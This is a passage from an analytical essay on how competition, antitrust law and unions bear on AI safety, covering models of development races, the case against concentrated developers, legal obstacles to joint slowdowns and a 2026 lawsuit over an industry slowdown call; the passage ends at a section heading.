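Invention also speeds AI up, and the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to invent than a competitive firm, because an invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. In the chip example, suppose an invention cuts the unit cost from 20 to 10. The monopolist's profit rises from 1,600 to 2,025, a gain of 425. In a competitive market, the inventor starts with no profit. It can charge just under its rivals' cost of 20, sell 80 units at a margin of 10, and gain 800, nearly twice as much as the monopolist.

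If rivals copied an invention at once, the inventor's gain would vanish, which is why governments grant patents. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built this idea into their theory of growth, in which firms fund research because they hope to earn temporary monopoly profits. Goldstein and Salib rely on the same reasoning when they warn that antitrust action against AI companies could reduce innovation.

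Aghion and several colleagues later found both effects in data on British companies, in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). As competition increased, companies produced more patents up to a point and then fewer. Close rivals innovate to get ahead of each other, but a company far behind may give up if competition would wipe out its reward for catching up. Frontier AI developers are closely matched and still earn large sums from each advance, so more competition would probably speed up their progress.

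Economists usually count faster innovation as a benefit, but someone who fears the next AI capability would count it as a harm unless competition also improves safeguards. Competition may improve safeguards against faults that customers notice, such as unreliable answers. Customers have much less reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

### Racing to the precipice

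*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of how rivalry leads AI developers to cut precautions. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

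A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If *n* teams all choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and each such win is worth *se* more than a rival's. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

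*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams each choose one fifth, which gives an 80% chance. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win with its current precautions, and so has less to lose by cutting them.

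The table applies the paper's formulas to teams that value a rival's safe success half as much as their own (*e* = 0.5). A low *μ* means cutting corners can easily outweigh skill, and a high *μ* means the more skilled team usually wins.

| What teams know | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
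| Only their own ability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Of the cases considered here, extra teams lower the risk only when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. When every team's ability is public, the strongest team only has to move fast enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. With more teams, the runner-up is usually closer, so the leader has less room for caution.

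### Newer models of the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once and has no budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a budget that firms divide between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out still suffers from a rival's catastrophe, so it "may as well participate".

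This model complicates the case for scarce chips. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but when there are few firms it can also make them safer, because they can spend more on precautions. The economists therefore see some merit in having fewer, better-resourced developers, whereas Solow's argument would favour keeping all developers short of resources.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race between AI labs quantitatively, covering the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to advancing capabilities. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up.

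A lab decides by comparing what it gains and loses from one more month of delay. It has to wait longer for its profits, which costs it a fraction *r* of their value. It also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize for leading. Against this, the world becomes safer, but each of *N* labs counts only its own 1/*N* share of the danger it adds. A racing lab accepts the month only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least

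*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *κ* is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early and *π* is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. Labs under a common rule would accept the month if it reduced the danger by *r*.

| Arrangement | Required fall in danger per month of delay | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
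| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75% is an assumption, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also chose the strength of the prize so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capabilities. A common rule that almost stops research is an extreme result, partly because the labs in the model earn nothing from customers along the way. The direction of the results is more informative than the percentages. It also holds without the table's important assumption that adding a lab doesn't by itself add danger. If each new lab does add danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations.

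Having more labs also makes an outside campaign to slow one of them more likely to backfire, at least in Gan's model. Rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is large enough compared with what each surviving lab would be worth without it, and they speed up if the prize is smaller. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, it must be more than three times that value, and with five, more than fifteen times.

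More labs need not mean more racing if no lab can keep a lead. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability research immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But real labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. His model also covers only the danger of AI escaping control, so it leaves out criminals and terrorists who could use the published work.

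Firms may also restrain each other without any outside rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the danger is small, but they hold back if it is large because each would lose all its future profits in a disaster. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

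Transparency helps these firms, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals usually does harm. The results differ because those teams choose only once, while firms that compete repeatedly can use what they learn to respond when a rival rushes. AI developers release new systems every few months, so the newer model fits them better in this respect. But it has only two firms, and watching four or five rivals would probably be harder.

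Choi and colleagues find that competition can even make firms too cautious. In their model, two firms choose whether to release an AI system early or test it first. Each may release its system prematurely to win customers. But if testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Similar technologies make a premature release more likely, because if one system proves safe, the other probably is too, and a firm that waits will face an established rival. Adding developers who all build nearly the same thing could therefore encourage premature releases without adding much variety.

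These arguments are theoretical, and there is little evidence about real developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) comes closest to testing them. Participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all encouraged unsafe choices. Their general taste for risk could not fully explain these choices. Players in a game have far less at stake than a company does, but they also have no safety staff or regulators to stop them.

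### The case against a few powerful firms

If racing were the only danger, the models would mostly support having fewer developers. Anti-monopoly writers point to other dangers. In *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, von Thun (2023) argues on behalf of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, that concentration creates single points of failure, lets companies capture their regulators, and gives a few firms too much power over everyone else.

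His first point is that hospitals, banks and government offices that rely on the same few systems could all fail together. If each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year and everyone uses the same model, there is a 1% chance that everyone is affected that year. If customers are instead spread equally over five models with unrelated faults, the chance that at least one model fails rises to 4.9%, but all five will almost never fail in the same year. On average, 1% of customers are affected each year in both cases.

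Having five models instead of one is clearly safer if the damage depends on how many customers are hit at once, since a society can cope with losing a fifth of its systems more easily than all of them. It is more dangerous if a single faulty model can endanger everyone, because there are five chances of disaster. A policy that increases the number of models can therefore make power cuts and bank failures less likely but a loss of control over AI more likely. The benefit also depends on the faults being unrelated, since five applications that use the same model or data centre still share a single point of failure.

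Rich companies can influence regulators by paying for lobbyists and offering expertise that governments lack. A few large firms can also agree on what to ask for more easily than hundreds of small ones. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, fits von Thun's expectation that voluntary commitments would be toothless. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. But the government may have wanted mild terms anyway.

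Competition can produce the same kind of lobbying. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the race contributes to lobbying for deregulation, because firms don't want anything to slow them down. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms trapped in a race may welcome rules that bind all of them. Regulators can also inspect a few developers more easily than many. Von Thun thought companies would use talk of extinction to distract lawmakers from present harms, so he and many safety advocates would disagree about what counts as regulatory capture.

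Von Thun's third worry is the hardest to dismiss. He was writing about companies that overcharge customers, control what people read and dictate terms to other businesses. More capable AI makes the worry more serious. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize or abuse power needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. An organisation whose AI systems do that work needs fewer willing people. The danger depends much more on who gives the orders than on what customers pay. At most frontier developers, that is a few founders with voting control or a small board.

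Several developers of similar strength can limit one another. If one company's models start breaking into other organisations' systems, a rival's models may be able to detect and stop them. But this protection requires rivals to be close behind, and in theoretical models of AI races, a close runner-up drives the leader to cut precautions. A large lead gives a developer time to be careful but leaves nobody able to resist it. Whether a large lead is safer than close competition depends on whether AI that escapes its owners' control is a bigger danger than AI that obeys them.

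### One project or several?

Some people would take concentration to its limit by merging the leading developers into one project, perhaps under government control. OpenAI promised a voluntary version of this in its 2018 charter. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

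A merger of American developers would give the combined project a longer lead. If the leading American developer would reach a dangerous capability in month 12, another American company in month 15 and a foreign one in month 21, the first has a lead of only three months. A merged project would have at least nine months, which it could use for testing. It could also have all the best safety researchers work on the most advanced model.

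The foreign developer would still be competing, however. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled an international race to artificial general intelligence and concluded that incentives will probably continue to favour acceleration. A government project could intensify the race if other states took it for a weapons programme and sped up their own. A merged project might also use its lead to get further ahead.

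A single project would also face fewer outside checks than developers do now. A worried researcher could no longer resign and join a more careful competitor. Nobody outside would have a model good enough to test the project's claims, and if its approach to safety were wrong, no other developer would be trying a different one. There would be only one set of secrets to protect, but it would be a bigger target for spies. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought weighed these arguments in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) and leaned against centralising, mainly because it would concentrate power.

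One reason to wait before concentrating AI development is that governments could merge several companies in an emergency, but might find it very hard to split up a project that already had overwhelming power. The risk in waiting is that an emergency could come too quickly for governments to arrange a merger.

One less drastic option is a cautious public project that would run alongside private developers and encourage them to be more careful. UChicago News reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see merit in this idea. Another option is a speed limit that binds every company. In Gan's formula, a single lab would require each month of delay to reduce danger by only 0.25%, the same as several labs under a common rule. Such a rule could therefore make labs as cautious as a merger would, while leaving several organisations able to check one another. But a government would have to impose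 it, because rivals who agreed on a speed limit themselves could be breaking competition law.

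## Competition law as a safety tool and as an obstacle to joint restraint

Competition law (antitrust in the US) could help or hinder AI safety. Authorities can use it to reduce the power of the largest companies, as anti-monopoly campaigners want. But it also limits agreements between rivals, so it could stop developers from slowing down together.

### What competition law can do

In the United States, a company may legally hold a monopoly that it won with a better product. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids it from protecting that monopoly by excluding rivals, for example by paying shops to refuse their products. Section 1 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers that are likely to harm competition.

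The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal competition law. States and private parties can also sue, and private parties who win can collect three times their losses. A court can stop a merger, ban a practice, make a company give rivals access to its data or systems, or break the company up. Break-ups are rare and slow. The government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company split up in 1984. A judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in 2000, but an appeals court reversed the order a year later.

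Legislators can go further and treat a service as a utility, like electricity. The provider must then serve every customer on fair terms, often at prices a regulator approves.

### The anti-monopoly programme

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose relying mainly on rules set in advance. They would keep antitrust suits but expect them to fall short, because cases take years, deal with one practice at a time, and come before courts that have narrowed the law over the past four decades. They also reject the common view that AI changes too fast to regulate, because the structure of the industry is fairly stable even though its products change quickly. For example, only one company in the world, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the smallest chips.

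Their programme has four parts:

- Industrial policy would use subsidies and government purchasing to support more than one supplier of chips and other inputs.
- Utility-style rules could separate a cloud business from the AI products that run on it, make systems work together, require equal treatment of customers, or control prices.
- Public options would offer government-run computing or other resources alongside private ones.
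- Cooperatives would make the users of an AI business its owners.

The Open Markets Institute, the think tank behind von Thun's case against AI monopolies, supports many of the same measures, including utility-style rules for cloud computing.

The two law professors are worried about high prices, fragile supply chains, inequality and the influence of a few rich companies on democracy. They expect their rules to increase innovation, because businesses that depend on a large supplier would no longer fear that it would favour its own products. Most of the innovation they have in mind is in applications, which probably adds less to the risk of catastrophe than training more capable models does, so it may be less of a drawback for someone who wants AI to advance more slowly.

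### How each remedy would affect safety decisions

These remedies would change a developer's rivals, owners or suppliers, which might affect its safety decisions, but none would require it to test a model or delay its release.

Blocking mergers keeps developers separate, which preserves the pressure to race, but a worried researcher can still move to a more careful company. A strict merger policy would also make it harder to combine the leading developers into one cautious project.

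A ban on exclusionary conduct mostly helps rivals reach customers. If Google can't pay phone makers to install only its own AI assistant, OpenAI and Anthropic may gain users and revenue. The ban doesn't require them to spend that revenue on safeguards, and they can spend it on larger models instead.

Breaking up the companies would have a larger but less predictable effect. If a law forbade cloud providers to own any part of an AI developer, Amazon would have to sell its stake in Anthropic, and Alphabet would have to give up either Google Cloud or Google DeepMind. An independent DeepMind could no longer draw on Alphabet's advertising profits and would need outside investors, so it would be more exposed to pressure both from funders who want safety and from those who want speed. Amazon would no longer profit from Anthropic's rising value, but it would still want to sell Anthropic as much computing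 power as possible.

Rules that make it easier to switch between models would give customers more leverage over their suppliers. A bank that distrusts its supplier's safeguards could leave within days, but so could a customer who finds the safeguards annoying.

A duty to treat all customers equally could even weaken pressure for safety. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Google might one day want to refuse computing power to a reckless developer, or to sell it only if an outsider tests the developer's models. The duty would prevent both unless the law allowed refusals on safety grounds.

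Utility regulation is the most promising remedy for safety, because it creates a regulator that supervises the company continuously. A regulator that approves prices and new investment could also ask for safety tests, and a cap on profits would reduce the reward for being first. But utilities often earn a fixed rate of return on whatever they build, which encourages them to build too much, so a badly designed regime could speed up the expansion that safety advocates want to restrain. If a regulator allows a 10% return and capital costs the company 8%, every extra $10 billion of data centres adds $200 million a year to its profits.

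A public computing service could give safety researchers access to chips they can't afford now. Cooperatives would give users a vote. Users want reliable models, but like other customers, they have less reason to pay to protect strangers.

### What authorities have done so far

The table shows the main cases that involve frontier developers or their suppliers.

| Case | Began | Result | Time taken |
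|---|---|---|---|
| American suit over Google search | October 2020 | Ban on exclusive deals and an order to share some data; both sides appealed | 59 months to the decision on remedies |
| FTC suit against Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm | December 2021 | Nvidia abandoned the purchase | 2 months |
| British review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | December 2023 | Did not qualify as a merger | 15 months |
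| FTC study of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's AI partnerships | January 2024 | Staff report, no charges | 12 months |
| EU check on Microsoft and OpenAI | January 2024 | Did not qualify as a merger | 5 months |
| British reviews of Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic | April and July 2024 | Neither qualified for investigation | 5 and 4 months |
| American inquiry into Nvidia | Reported in August 2024 | Still only a reported inquiry in March 2026 | At least 19 months |
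| Chinese inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company | December 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach | 9 months to that finding |
| EU case over Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots from WhatsApp | December 2025 | Preliminary objections; Meta then offered access for a fee | 3 months to the offer |

The FTC's study came closest to examining the relationships that matter for safety. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had gained rights to be consulted and, in some cases, rights of control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff warned that such deals could limit other start-ups' access to chips and engineers and give the investors sensitive information about the developers. The study examined competition, so it didn't assess whether the investors' rights made developers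 more or less careful.

The Google case nearly affected a frontier developer directly. In November 2024 the Department of Justice asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that the sale would harm it, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. Judge Amit Mehta then declined to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser. He barred exclusive deals for Google's search engine and its Gemini assistant, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies.

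These remedies may help rivals build better search products, but they set no conditions on how anyone trains or tests a model. A judge also can't easily correct a market that changes greatly before the judgment. Between the filing of this case and the remedy, OpenAI advanced from GPT-3 to GPT-5.

Scrutiny can also change behaviour without a ruling. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 while American, British and European authorities were examining the partnership. Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat because the new board had made progress. If the inquiries influenced the decision, they left OpenAI's largest backer with less opportunity to raise safety and other concerns with the board.

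There is no public sign that any of these cases changed a frontier model's training, release date or safeguards. Nvidia's failed purchase of Arm is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows how the chip market would have developed if the deal had gone through.

### Why an agreement to slow down can look like a cartel

If pressure on one developer fails because its rivals carry on, the obvious answer is for all of them to slow down together. But competition law treats agreements between competitors to limit production as highly suspect, because they usually raise prices and profits at customers' expense.

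American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing each agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. This usually requires a long and expensive inquiry. But some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning that the court condemns them without hearing any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts skip the inquiry because such agreements are so rarely good for customers that examining each one would waste time.

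In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a joint pause could fall into this second group, because developers would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Developers could reply that existing models would stay on sale and only improvements would be delayed, but this may not help much, because authorities have also acted against agreements to hold back improvements. In 1969 the American government accused carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces smog, and they settled the case by promising to stop. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. In both cases, however, the carmakers were holding back technology that protected the public.

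AI developers would have a good safety reason for agreeing to slow down, but courts may refuse to consider it. An association of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for customers, so an industry could not defend a limit on competition by arguing that competition was dangerous.

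Even under the rule of reason, courts mainly count benefits to competition. Developers could argue that customers will buy more AI if they trust it. They would find it harder to rely on the benefit to people who never buy AI but could die in a catastrophe.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different because its dangers are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. A judge might therefore be more lenient toward a pause that follows a failed safety test. The Supreme Court has also made exceptions where a product can't exist without cooperation, as with sports leagues, whose teams must agree on the rules. But a company's lawyers have to give advice before anyone knows how a court will rule, and they may well advise against a pause that could lead to years of litigation, even if the company would probably win.

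### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

Most safety work between rivals carries much less legal risk than a pause. Felstead (2025) analyses the main forms in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The table combines his analysis with the ordinary rules on sharing commercial information.

| What developers do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses on its own | Low | There is no agreement |
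| They test each other's released models | Low | They reveal little that affects sales |
| They share reports of accidents and near misses | Low | The same, if they leave out commercial plans |
| They test each other's unreleased models | Uncertain | Each may learn what the other will release and when |
| Each promises a shared auditor to pause if any developer's model fails a test | Considerable | One company's failure restricts another's output |
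| They sign a contract to pause together | High | It restricts output directly |
| They agree on a minimum price to pay for safety work | Very high | It fixes prices |
| They all pause because a law requires it | None | They are obeying the law |

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have left out unreleased models for fear of antitrust scrutiny. Another possible reason is that neither company would want a rival to study its next product.

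Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the pausing schemes. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops working on it and the other developers hear about the result. They also stop working on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and put precautions in place. A scheme that companies are free to ignore carries little legal risk, but a company that expects the others to carry on has little reason to stop. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make the scheme more reliable, but as Felstead points out, they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

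In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead. This raises a similar problem. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop, but the rival would have to accept the help. Felstead thinks the arrangement could then count as an agreement to restrict output. But the promise is so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

Suppliers of computing power face legal risks too. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to sell only to developers that pass a safety test, an excluded developer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. One supplier could usually set the same condition alone, because American companies are mostly free to choose their customers. But the excluded developer could then buy from another supplier.

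### The slowdown call and the lawsuit

The legal problem became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies, or at least enabled them with a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

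Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would go ahead without an exemption or a new law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and they are asking for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

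*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that every factual source in the complaint is a press report or a public statement by a named executive. The subscribers allege that the companies made their agreement entirely in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. This gives executives a reason not to ask whether a safety agreement is legal, because asking may give future plaintiffs evidence.

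The subscribers don't claim the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies control its safety.

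The subscribers' hardest task may be proving that there was an agreement. Courts don't infer a conspiracy just because rivals behave alike, and four executives who say that AI should advance more slowly have not agreed on how much more slowly, or for how long. The weeks of private work that Lehane confirmed are more useful to the subscribers, but that work may have concerned only testing or security. The subscribers must also prove that they lost something, which is difficult if models kept improving quickly. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had offered to stop training models.

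Public statements can still cause legal trouble. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive told investors on a call the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. A developer that announces "we will slow down if they do" runs a similar risk. An unconditional announcement carries a much smaller risk but also has much less effect on rivals.

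The damages are uncertain but could be large. Suppose 5 million subscribers pay $240 a year and a court finds that a slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less. Their loss would be $60 million a year, or $180 million after tripling. The companies could easily afford that, but business customers might bring the same claim. Tripling 5% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue gives about $2.5 billion. American law also lets plaintiffs collect the whole sum from any one member of a conspiracy.

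Altman's position is sound for much safety work. Most of the cooperation Felstead considers would probably survive an antitrust challenge. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers can do more joint safety work than one might conclude from the argument over a waiver. But an agreement on pace, the main subject of Amodei's essay, carries the most legal risk.

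### Ways to make safety cooperation lawful

The quickest solution is guidance from the authorities. From 2000 to 2024 the Department of Justice and the FTC had guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which set out "safety zones" for cooperation they would not normally challenge. One covered groups with a combined share of no more than 20% of a market. Another covered research projects with at least three independent rivals. The leading AI developers would have qualified for neither, because they hold too much of the market and have too few rivals.

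The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024. Felstead wants new ones that explicitly cover AI safety, and by June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into whether to issue guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law leaves enough room for safety cooperation or the agencies need to clarify it.

Developers could also describe a specific plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge it. In 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days, so the process need not be slow. But letters and guidelines do not stop states or private customers from suing, so a promise from President Trump's officials would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. A new administration can also reverse the department's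 position.

Only Congress can give fuller protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason. Participants who notify the government in advance can also limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. Joint safety testing would probably qualify, but the law excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. Felstead suggests that Congress add an exception for transparent, temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and are open to review.

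Congress could also copy its 2015 cybersecurity law, which lets companies exchange information about threats without breaking antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argues for a bill to protect cooperation on AI security. In May 2025, the Law Reform Institute drafted an exemption like the 2015 one for dangers from frontier models. The draft covers providing "information or assistance" to investigate or reduce a danger. This would protect a warning about a dangerous model, but it is much less clear that it would protect an agreement to stop training one.

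Earlier in 2026, before the slowdown call, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had not enacted any exemption when the subscribers sued.

An existing law, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, could cover more than information sharing. It lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when national defence requires it, and gives companies that follow such an agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using it for an AI pause would be new, and officials would have to be willing to sponsor the agreement.

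A law that requires every frontier developer to pause after a failed safety test would avoid the antitrust problem. The companies could lobby for it together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely one in the near term.

An American waiver would not bind other countries. European Union law expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development, although it allows some that bring wider benefits. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and Constantin notes that Europe has no authority they can ask for a waiver like the one Amodei wants. The European Commission sometimes gives informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance doesn't bind the courts.

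### Would an exemption protect the leading companies?

President Trump's administration reacted coldly to Amodei's request. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. According to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), he said the rules would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the same objection from the administration. Ferguson had opposed the withdrawal of the old guidelines in 2024, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption.

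Some anti-monopoly campaigners agree with him. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", but offers a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

A pause might appeal even to companies that care nothing about safety. If two developers evenly split a market that brings in $30 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each spends $10 billion a year training its next model, each keeps $5 billion. If they agree to stop training, each keeps $15 billion. If smaller rivals then take a third of the market, each still keeps $10 billion, twice as much as before the pause. Real developers could lose far more by pausing, but a regulator can't assume that a pause would reduce their profits.

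Anthropic's defenders reply that its proposals burden only the leading developers. A post in The Code/X Archive, written from the company's side, points out that a California safety law Anthropic supported exempts developers below a $500 million threshold. It adds that the slowdown Anthropic prefers would restrain only the very best models and let companies that are catching up continue at full speed.

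That design answers much of Ferguson's objection, but the slowdown can't delay the most dangerous capabilities for longer than the leaders' head start over companies outside the agreement. For a longer delay, the rule would have to bind those companies once they catch up. They have little reason to volunteer, and a government that forces them to stop at the leaders' level would be protecting the leaders from competition.

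## Trade union bargaining inside AI companies

AI companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law, but American antitrust law largely exempts ordinary union activity, so researchers at several developers could jointly demand more caution. They would do this through collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates with an employer on behalf of a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. The union first needs recognition, which means the employer accepts it as those workers' negotiator, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

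### The case for a researchers' union

*Unions for AI safety?*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the people who design and train AI models could slow the work even if management objected, because their expertise is scarce and developers can't easily replace them. Unions in other industries often negotiate with several competing companies at once. A union with members at every leading AI developer could ask all of them for a pause or more testing, and call strikes at several of them if they refused. Striking at the leader's close rivals too would prevent most of the progress that would otherwise offset a slowdown at the leader. The proposal adds that unions protect workers who report dangers.

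A union loses its antitrust exemption, however, if it combines with businesses to control a market. The Supreme Court ruled this way in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), against an electricians' union that had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep outside equipment out of New York. A researchers' union would therefore be on safer ground making its own demands of each company than helping the companies arrange a joint slowdown. It would also have to win recognition at each company separately, because American law doesn't let a union force rival companies to bargain as a group.

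Researchers seem hard to replace for now. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind worries so much about losing people that it hasn't had layoffs in years. But a strike would halt research before it halted products, because a trained model can keep answering customers' questions without its designers. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher, points out, however, that these systems need continuous maintenance. Some staff told Steinhorn that they want to unionise before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

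Persuading them to act together is harder. Only 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% of workers elsewhere, according to official figures cited by Steinhorn. She puts this down partly to high pay and stock options. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* describes Silicon Valley's white-collar staff as largely detached from organised labour, though AI is giving them new reasons to join. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff acted together within days, without a union, to bring Altman back, but they had a financial stake in his return. Researchers striking for caution would risk the value of their own shares.

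### Would researchers ask for caution?

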